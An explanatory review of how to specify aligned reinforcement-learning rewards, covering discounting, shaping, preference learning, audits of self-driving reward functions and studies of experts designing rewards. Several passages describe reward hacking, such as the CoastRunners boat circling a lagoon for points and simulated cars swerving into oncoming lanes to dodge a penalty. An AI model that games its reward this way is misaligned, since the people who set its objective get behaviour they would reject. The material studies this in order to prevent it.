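# Specifying aligned reinforcement learning objectives when human preferences are hard to elicit

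## What it means to specify an objective, and when it counts as aligned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical signal called reward. Researchers have used it to master Go and chess, control cooling in data centres and refine language models. The system is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent is in a state (a chess position, or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each action in each state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end.

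Taking the largest reward on offer at each step would often be a bad plan, since a small sacrifice now can pay off later. The algorithm therefore aims at the return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards usually scaled down:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here τ is the trajectory, r₁ is the reward after the first action, and γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately and as 7.29 if it comes three steps later. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual reason for discounting, which is that the plain sum can grow without limit in a task with no end, and a γ below 1 keeps it finite. Practitioners often discount in tasks that do end, too, although they don't need to do so to keep the sum finite.

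None of this determines what the reward should be, so a person has to supply it, and usually a separate agent maximises it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the designer, who has the preferences, from the agent, which receives only a signal that reflects them.

### Ranking trajectories and lotteries

An agent's objective consists of a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor. Together they rank all possible trajectories by return. Because actions can have uncertain outcomes, they must also rank trajectory lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. They rank these by expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. The stakeholder is the person whose preferences the objective should express. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement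 Learning Problems*, define an objective as aligned when it ranks trajectories and lotteries as the stakeholder does.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the definition with a driving example from *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*, a 2024 workshop paper by W. Bradley Knox and James MacGlashan. Suppose a safe drive to the destination has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and crashing has −50. Nearly anyone would rank the three outcomes in that order. If setting out carries a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. This is higher than the 0 for staying parked, so under this objective the car should go, but most people would leave it parked.

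The fault shows up only when someone asks about lotteries. The reward function ranks the parked car above that gamble only if the return of a crash is below −90. If the stakeholder would refuse even a 1% chance of crashing, the return has to be below −990. The designer sets how much risk the car should accept by choosing the size of the penalty, even if they don't think of it that way. Published rewards for self-driving cars have often gotten this wrong.

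The definition assumes that the stakeholder has such a ranking and that some reward function can reproduce it, but neither is certain. Most algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Markov rewards cannot express certain tasks, an established result from which *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2024) starts.

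Definitions of alignment can also treat the discount factor γ differently. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a reward function expresses a person's preferences if it ranks lotteries correctly in the limit as γ approaches 1, which in effect treats people as perfectly patient. Muslimani and colleagues judge each reward function together with its particular γ. That seems better for engineering, since an agent trained with γ = 0.99 maximises the return at 0.99 rather than in the limit.

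### A grid world with one goal

A grid world is a board of cells on which an agent moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. In Knox's version, reaching the goal cell ends the task, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The stakeholder wants the agent to reach the goal in the shortest average time, wherever it starts.

One suitable reward function gives −1 for every step until the agent arrives. A trajectory of 12 steps then has a return of −12. A policy's expected return is minus the average number of steps it takes, so ranking policies by expected return ranks them by how quickly they arrive on average.

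A beginner might prefer to encourage the agent, with +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The return now counts goal-approaching moves. An agent that steps forward, back, forward and back again collects 1 on every round trip, and it can do so for ever, whereas reaching the goal ends the task and the income with it. The best policy under this reward is never to arrive. (With heavy discounting, at a γ below about 0.62, arriving would become the best policy again, which is one reason to treat the reward and the discount factor as a unit.)

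In a subtler case from Knox's slides, the agent receives 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. Knox calls this reward misaligned, even though the highest-earning agent walks straight to the goal. The problem appears when comparing imperfect agents. Suppose that walking into a wall leaves an agent where it was, and that one agent bumps into a wall twice while another takes one step away from the goal and then one step back. Both waste two steps, so the stakeholder is indifferent between them, but the first earns −2 for those steps and the second only −1. Agents spend much of their training short of the best policy, and Muslimani and colleagues argue that the ranking of imperfect behaviour matters most when an agent continues to learn in use. The reward also depends on the designer knowing which moves lead to the goal, so it misdirects the agent if the goal moves or the designer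 has misread the map.

Some changes to a reward function are harmless. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding a constant to every step also preserves the ranking if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. In the grid world their lengths differ, so adding 2 to each −1 changes the ranking. The agent then earns +1 for every step it stays away from the goal.

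### Writing the reward by hand

Designers either write a reward function by hand, as in the grid world, or fit one to human judgments, which is called reward learning. Outside toy problems, a designer who writes the reward by hand can seldom measure what people want, and so uses a measurable substitute, called a proxy reward.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of a proxy going wrong, in which an agent was trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing and used it as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three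 targets, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward in a way the stakeholder would reject. Laidlaw (2025) opens *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with the same boat and remarks that people have mostly recognised the phenomenon on sight. He defines it as pursuing the proxy outside a range of familiar behaviour in a way that makes the system do worse at the true objective. The boat fits this definition well enough, because hitting more targets goes along with progress in the race when someone drives round the course in the ordinary way, but not when the boat stays in the lagoon.

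Even when a designer can measure the right outcome, a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives the algorithm very little to learn from. The common remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards for helpful-looking intermediate behaviour to speed up learning. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. A bicycle moves along a line of four positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal earns an additional 100, without discounting. The designer then adds 3 for every move to the right. A move right followed by a move left now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than it could from any trip to the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in practice in 1998. They rewarded a learning cyclist for riding towards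 a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. For a move from s to the next state s′, the shaped reward is

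r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line still add 3 for each move to the right, but they also subtract 3 for each move to the left. Moving right and then back left therefore nets −2, as it did before shaping.

The general argument is short. Add up the shaping terms along a trajectory, discounting each one as the return does:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

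Every potential after the first appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the agent began. The returns of all trajectories from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In a task that ends, the potential of the final state is also left over, so the designer sets it to zero. Muslimani and colleagues prove a stronger result for endless tasks, that the whole ranking of lotteries is guaranteed to stay the same for every potential if and only if the lotteries share the same distribution of starting states. Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment, because any other added reward may make a worse policy come out on top.

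The γ in the formula is easy to overlook. Suppose a designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in a task with γ = 0.9. Climbing 3 units of potential and coming straight back earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, so the loop is profitable again. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) encounters this problem with step-by-step improvements, which do not cancel exactly under discounting, so it uses either a single reward at the end or a proper potential.

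Wiewiora (2003) proved that a learner that keeps running estimates of each action's value makes the same updates whether it receives potential-based shaping or starts with the potentials built into its estimates. This helps explain why the method is safe, since the shaping amounts to a first guess that experience can correct. Even so, most successes in robotics came from direct shaping without the guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot. Knox advises designers to write an aligned reward function first and keep any shaping in a separate function, so that they can plot both returns and see when the agent is improving only on the shaped one.

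DeepMind (2020) explains the boat race as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. This fits how the reward worked, since the agent gained reward for hitting a target and lost none by coming back to hit it again. But by OpenAI's account, the targets were how the game kept score, not an aid added to a reward for finishing, so repairing the shaping would not have rewarded the agent for finishing the race.

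### Learning the reward from comparisons

For some tasks nobody knows how to write even a passable reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave scrambling an egg as an example. Their alternative was to show people pairs of segments, short pieces cut from the agent's trajectories, and ask which was better. The clips lasted one to two seconds. A neural network then estimated a reward for each step, on the assumption that people's choices follow this formula:

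P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the estimated rewards over the two segments. If the sums are equal, the predicted chance of choosing segment 1 is 50%. If R₁ is larger by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is larger by 3, the chance is 95%. This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Chess ratings convert a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. The algorithm adjusts the network until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded answers as closely as possible. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the policy on the current reward estimate, and human judges compare new clips of its behaviour. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

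Researchers later applied the method to language models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with making ChatGPT possible and says it is now one of several components of the training that follows pretraining. He also notes that it often relies on proxy reward models, so learning the reward does not eliminate the proxy.

A preference model is a formula that links a hidden reward function to people's choices. The one Christiano and colleagues use makes strong assumptions. It assumes that people judge a clip by adding up its reward, but Knox and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, found that a model based on regret predicts real choices better. It also leaves out discounting, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

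When two clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the two sums. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the learned rewards to average zero. The choice of constant doesn't matter if all trajectories are equally long, but in the grid world it can determine whether the agent heads for the goal or keeps away from it. No number of comparisons between equally long clips would reveal the right value. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward function, up to differences that do not change the best behaviour.

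Comparisons also convey little about how much better one option is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example in which actions of type A always look worth 1 to the evaluator, while actions of type B look worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The evaluator will choose A in 60% of comparisons, although B averages 4.

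Three difficulties remain however the designer obtains the reward. The first is elicitation. Alignment depends on how people rank whole trajectories and lotteries over them, but the judgments they can give quickly, about a clip of a second or two, determine only part of that ranking. The second is measurement. The true reward function is usually unknown, so, as Casper and colleagues point out, engineers tend to test a learned reward by training a policy on it and examining the results. This mixes faults in the reward with faults in the training. The third is discounting. The choice of γ can change which policy is best, and Knox observes that people do not weigh outcomes by exponential discounting.

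## Ten published reward functions for self-driving cars

Almost everyone would rather cancel a trip than crash, even if they disagree about how fast to drive in the rain. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) used similarly easy judgments to check other researchers' published reward functions. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, 13 of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and chose ten to reconstruct in full. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive. For the other nine, the reviewers had to write to the authors. The reviewers picked the ten papers arbitrarily, so their counts show what was common but not exactly how common it was.

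### A crash halfway against a parked car

The simplest test compares two trajectories, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Any reasonable stakeholder would prefer the parked car, so an aligned reward function must give it the higher return. The test doesn't apply to one of the ten reward functions, because cars cannot collide in its task. Seven of the other nine gave the higher return to the trajectory that ends in a crash.

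The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. At each step the car receives

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is the progress in metres along the shortest route, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms are the changes in how much of the car is on the sidewalk (Δs) and in the opposite lane (Δo). Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car reaches 60 km/h, then leaves its lane completely and wrecks itself after 500 metres. Its return is

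500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 × 1 − 2 × 1 ≈ 501

The parked car gets 0, and a car that arrives gets 1,000 + 3 = 1,003. Total damage to the car reduces the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

Knox and colleagues did similar calculations for all nine reward functions. When a paper didn't give enough information to work out the route's length, they assumed 1 km.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
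|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving with turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving along a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
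| Junction with a blocked view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The table has the full sum, which also fits the paper's later results.)

In most of the reward functions that fail, reward accumulates as the car moves, and the crash penalty is small by comparison. The function for town driving with turn commands adds 60 points for every tenth of a second at 60 km/h and subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle, so less than 0.2 seconds of driving at that speed offsets a collision. The racing game is a special case, and the reviewers say it shouldn't have to meet the safety standards of real roads.

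Arriving has the highest return in every row, so a perfect driver will arrive, and a car trained on one of these rewards will not necessarily seek out crashes. But if the driver is imperfect, or the road is dangerous enough that even a good driver might crash, the car still gets a higher return by setting out than by staying put. A crash also reduces the return less the later it happens. Under the CARLA reward, a crash ten metres short of the destination loses only about 12 points out of 1,003.

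### How many crashes make a trip not worth taking

The rewards for the crowd and the junction ranked the parked car above the crash, so checking them further requires a lottery. For any reward that ranks arrival above parking and parking above a crash, there is some probability p of arriving at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

p × (return for arrival) + (1 − p) × (return for a crash) = return for staying parked

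In the earlier driving example, the returns were 10 for arrival, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, so the indifference point p solves 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than parking as long as fewer than one drive in six ends in a crash. If the route is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, a car at the indifference point completes five drives for each crash and covers another 5 km on the drive that fails, for a total of 55 km per collision. In general, the distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of the route.

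Expressing reward functions this way allows a comparison with human drivers. The junction reward works out to 0.11 km per collision and the crowd reward to 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported collision rates for Americans aged 50 to 60, who have the fewest collisions per kilometre, and those aged 16 and 17, who have the most. They multiplied the teenagers' rate by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the crowd reward, the stricter of the two, driving with a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would score higher than not driving. Police reports miss minor bumps, but not enough of them to explain a gap that large.

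The comparison implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision. To require that level of safety on a 10 km route, with a return of 10 for arriving and 0 for parking, a designer would have to set the return for a crash at about −2,000. Requiring the safety of a sober teenager would take about −74,000. Even a large penalty may not be enough if the training code clips rewards, which means limiting each one to a fixed range, a problem Knox warns about in his slides. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision becomes the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

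The results for these two tasks depend on how staying parked is scored. In both, the parked car is already on the road and loses reward at every step until time runs out, which is why it scores −120 in the crowd. If declining the trip scored 0 instead, the figure for the junction reward would change only to about 0.26 km per collision. Under the crowd reward, the car would never set out, since even a successful trip returns −31. The reviewers invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the qualitative results to hold. The crowd reward does remain misaligned, but it changes from making the car far too reckless to making it refuse every trip.

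### Shaping and tuning

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought that two more arguably did. Designers rewarded cars for overtaking and for keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for straying from the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the steering wheel or having the turn signal on. Each of these is a hint about how to drive, and each is bad in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

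Eight of the ten fully reconstructed rewards included shaping. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only the racing paper discussed the harm, reporting that its cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Most of the eight also judged their trained cars by some measure other than return, so it is hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a reward that hardly discouraged them.

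Eight author teams told the reviewers how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Each team wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This probably explains why the review found no car endlessly circling for points, since a designer would notice that and fix it. It may also explain the small crash penalties. A reward tuned until one algorithm learns to drive suits that algorithm, but later experiments confirmed that such a reward can be a poor choice for another.

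These habits have persisted. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that driving researchers still pay too little attention to reward design. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment and smooth steering among common rewards. It also describes a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a car would earn even while parked.

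### The case for small crash penalties

One practical reason to penalize crashes lightly is that a car crashes constantly when it is just learning, so a realistic penalty may teach it not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for learning depends on how well the car currently drives, but the right penalty for the task does not. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. In the second approach, the small penalty is only temporary shaping, so the final objective is still the aligned one. They left testing either approach on a driving task to future work.

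Cars do sometimes learn to stay still in practice. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that cars trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, barely moved when the reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Staying parked is the best policy under that reward because it gives nothing for making progress. The result is therefore little evidence about a heavy crash penalty combined with a proper reward for arriving. Another reward in the same comparison is closer to that case. It was designed for smooth driving, but its large safety penalties dominated and often made cars too conservative.

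Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, cite the review and share its dislike of elaborate shaping. They found that cars trained on Roach, a popular shaped reward, sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Roach rewarded the car at every step for having the right speed, which is zero at a red light, so the car could easily collect reward by waiting for the next red. Their replacement reward is the percentage of the route completed at each step, reduced for offences such as speeding, and any collision ends the drive. A full route earns 100. The extra penalty for a crash is 1, which they kept small so that a car early in training would not lose reward by starting to drive.

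This reward fails the crash-versus-parked test badly because it gives 50 − 1 = 49 to an otherwise clean drive that crashes halfway and 0 to staying parked. It also has a problem that Knox and colleagues had described for rewards based on the share of the route completed. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off, although most passengers would prefer the second.

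The simpler reward nevertheless trained better drivers. On a benchmark of CARLA routes full of dangerous situations, Jaeger and colleagues' agent scored 64 out of 100, against 22 for Roach with its original training settings, and its rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36, against 2.42 for Roach. Part of the gain came from training on far more data, which the simpler reward made possible. When the algorithm learned from 256 samples at a time, the shaped reward produced the higher score, 34 against 21. At 1,024 samples, the score with the shaped reward fell to 2, while the score with the simpler reward rose to 38.

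Jaeger and colleagues ask that the best possible policy under the reward also be the best under the benchmark's score. Their reward meets that standard, since only a complete and clean drive earns the full 100. Under the review's stricter standard, the reward must also rank bad drives correctly. The weaker standard is enough if training comes close to the best policy and safe driving is always possible. On a road where some risk is unavoidable, someone has to decide how much risk a trip is worth, and a crash penalty of 1 allows a lot of it.

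### Newer rewards under the same tests

The tests are quick enough to run on a reward function as soon as it is published. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If these are the only rewards and staying parked earns 0, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as fewer than five drives in seven end in a collision with a vehicle. The penalty for leaving the road is also −15, the same as for hitting a pedestrian, though few people would consider the two equally bad. Safe reinforcement learning methods can also limit danger through a separate constraint, so these calculations may not predict how the car behaves.

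Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, start from another ranking that nobody would defend. If an obstacle blocks the road and the reward penalizes every moment of delay, ramming the obstacle can score higher than waiting for it to clear. They doubt that changing the weights would fully solve this, because a penalty given only on impact ignores the risky driving that led up to it. Their reward drops the penalty for running out of time and adds one for getting too close to other vehicles and obstacles. It reduced collisions at intersections without traffic lights by 21% on average compared with baseline rewards. The penalty for closeness would count as shaping under the review's definition, and the team tuned the weight on crashes and arrivals by experiment, so they accept the review's criticism more than they follow its recommendations.

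The strongest evidence against reading too much into indifference points comes from self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars in a simulation. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with reward terms modelled on those of an earlier system called Gigaflow. A car earns 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints. At the highest setting, hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second subtracts 2. A car that crashes after four waypoints therefore gets 1 − 2 = −1, leaving aside some small terms, so this reward passes the crash-versus-parked test. But a car earns only 2 for the whole route, and driving still has a higher expected reward than parking as long as fewer than two in three drives end in such a crash.

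*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gigaflow itself averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation, after training on 1.6 billion km. Its exact weights may differ from those used in Tartu, but the general lesson is plausible. Avoiding a crash usually takes a skilled driver a little extra time at most, so even a modest penalty is enough. An indifference point is the worst crash rate at which the reward still favours driving, and a trained car can crash far less often.

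Both self-play systems also gave different cars different penalties during training and gave each car its own settings as an input, which produced a mix of cautious and reckless drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) does something similar. If reaching a goal earns a reward of 1 and a collision happens at 10 metres per second, its break-even crash rate ranges from one drive in two to one in five, depending on the settings. After training, the designer can choose how cautious the car should be, but only within the range it has practised.

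### What passing would prove

These tests don't require anyone to put a number on a crash or rank hundreds of drives, and the standard for acceptable risk comes from accident statistics. This avoids much of the difficulty of eliciting preferences, but only for choices so lopsided that everyone agrees. A designer needs finer judgments to set the penalty itself. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, and point out that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Passenger comfort and the inconvenience of a cancelled trip have no such official dollar value.

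The Tartu cars show that a reward can rank a parked car above a crash and still get much else wrong. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the incoming lane and penalized cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to avoid the line by swerving into the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this maneuver. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike their simulator, also counts cars that have crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light changes.

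The reward had no term for stop signs either, because the map did not distinguish them from yield signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations the team watched, the car had no one to yield to. In 14%, it drove through and created a dangerous situation. The review includes checks for loopholes and missing terms, but they require someone to watch the trained cars or think of the missing outcome beforehand. A pair of drives can expose a fault only if someone thinks to compare them, and the result is either pass or fail, which is why Muslimani and colleagues later developed a graded score.

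## Experts writing rewards for a small survival task, and a procedure to replace trial and error

Most people who design rewards do so by trial and error, as the driving teams did. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners at companies and universities. Of these, 22 had refined their most recent reward this way. Eighteen had judged a reward by watching the agent after training, and only two had scored example trajectories, the kind of check that exposed the flaws in the driving rewards.

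Booth and colleagues used Hungry-Thirsty, a grid world from earlier research, to study how trial and error affects a reward, because they already knew the right answer for this task. Muslimani and colleagues later reused it to test their alignment score.

### The Hungry-Thirsty task

An agent lives for 200 steps on a small grid with some internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions change between training runs. At each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. Eating relieves hunger for one step, but only if the agent is at the food and isn't thirsty. Drinking works only at the water, and afterwards thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

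The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. An aligned reward is easy to write, since it can give 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the return equals the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, which is what the designer wants to maximise. But some algorithms learn slowly from this reward, which tempts designers to add a reward for quenching thirst.

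### Rewards that work with one algorithm and fail with another

Booth and colleagues first tested rewards without any human designers. They drew each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that plainly favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained agents on each one with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action seems in each state. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training, and repeated this with other discount factors.

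The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of 0.07 (identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0). One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 runs of 400,000 steps each, agents trained with this reward averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8 and 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

Changing the algorithm also changed how the rewards ranked. Booth and colleagues compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 rewards written by people. Only the PPO and A2C rankings were at all alike, with a tau of 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In thirty further runs the gap was smaller, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

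Some results are more encouraging for designers who use the true measure as the reward. It was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. In the Q-learning search, the best reward at γ = 0.99 gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it wasn't. This is the true measure multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05, which leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged because every run lasts 200 steps. When Booth and colleagues retested this reward at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, it did at least as well as the rewards that had been best at those values. It did clearly worse than another reward when they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the table.

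### Thirty experts with an hour each

The main study gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to work on the same task. Each chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents and submitted the best combination. They thought aloud as they worked. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a 6×6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4×4 grid.

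Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and discount factor directly, without a learning algorithm, so poor training could not explain any failure. Of the 30 submissions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 people (53%) had written objectives whose best policies failed this harder version.

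The table shows the true measure and two of the submissions that failed.

| State of the agent | True measure | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Participant 25 explained the numbers as a ranking of states. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and got the maximum, being both was worst and got −1, and being free of thirst seemed better than being free of hunger. An agent rewarded this way stands at the water and drinks until time runs out, even though the ranking sounds reasonable as a description of how pleasant each state is.

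Staying at the water earns more reward than a trip to food nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid. On the way out the agent is hungry but not thirsty, just as it would be at the water, so it loses no reward. At the food it gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 per step over staying put. Thirst returns after ten steps on average, so the total gain is about 7. The agent then walks back thirsty, losing 1.3 per step for nine steps, or 11.7. Even a successful trip leaves it 4.7 worse off, and on about 61% of trips it would get thirsty before it arrived.

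Adding a constant to all four numbers would not help, since only the gaps between them affect this sum. Participant 23 noticed that an agent might prefer to collect reward at the water, and said that a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, but still submitted a reward with one. Under that reward, a successful nine-step trip gains about 5 and loses 4.95, and once failed trips are counted, staying at the water is better.

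Most of the experts (83%) scored states by desirability in this way, while only 30% mentioned that reward adds up over time. Knox wonders in his slides whether the word "reward" causes the mistake, since it suggests approval for being in a good state, whereas the algorithm is adding up a total. Nearly all the experts (97%) also used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true measure.

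Booth and colleagues report that 68% of the experts overfitted their rewards, meaning they tuned them too closely to one training set-up. This figure covers only the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Booth and colleagues counted an expert as overfitting if a reward the expert had tried and rejected beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps with any of three standard algorithms. Participant 20 rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The submitted reward divided by 100 is close to the rejected one, so DDQN probably did poorly more because of the size of the reward values than because of which behavior they rewarded.

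The 68% is less reliable than the 53% because it depends on averages of ten runs. Such averages can shift a lot, as the DDQN score did when it fell from 232,055 to about 139,000 on retesting. With several rewards and three algorithms to compare, some gaps of 20,000 could be due to chance. A stricter measure, based on the average across the three algorithms, puts overfitting at 46%. An overfitted reward may also be well aligned but hard for some algorithms to learn from. The 53% concerns what the objective rewards, which better training would not fix.

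Part of the difficulty may come from having to write a single reward that works in every layout. In a user study in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people used sliders to set either one reward for all the grid worlds or a separate reward for each. An algorithm then inferred a common reward from the separate ones. Designing the rewards separately took less time and led to better behaviour.

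### Goals and rewards in the hands of non-experts

If experts write rewards badly, people without training might do worse, and might find it easier to state a goal. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this with simulated robots that moved a suitcase, stacked blocks or drove a passenger. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot's behaviour and specified it both as a goal and as a reward. They stated the goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and wrote the reward by filling in a grid with a score for taking each action while each fact was true.

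Participants got 18% of the goals right, compared with 47% of the rewards. They kept ticking facts that were true only partway through the task. For example, they ticked that the robot was holding the suitcase, though it had put the suitcase down by the end. A reward can include such intermediate steps without contradiction. After the team changed the videos to show when facts stopped being true, five participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In a third version, where 15 people scored facts without reference to actions, both figures were 67%.

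Another 15 people saw a finished goal or reward and had to pick which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. But writing a reward took 149 seconds, compared with 82 for a goal. People also found writing rewards more taxing, and most preferred goals.

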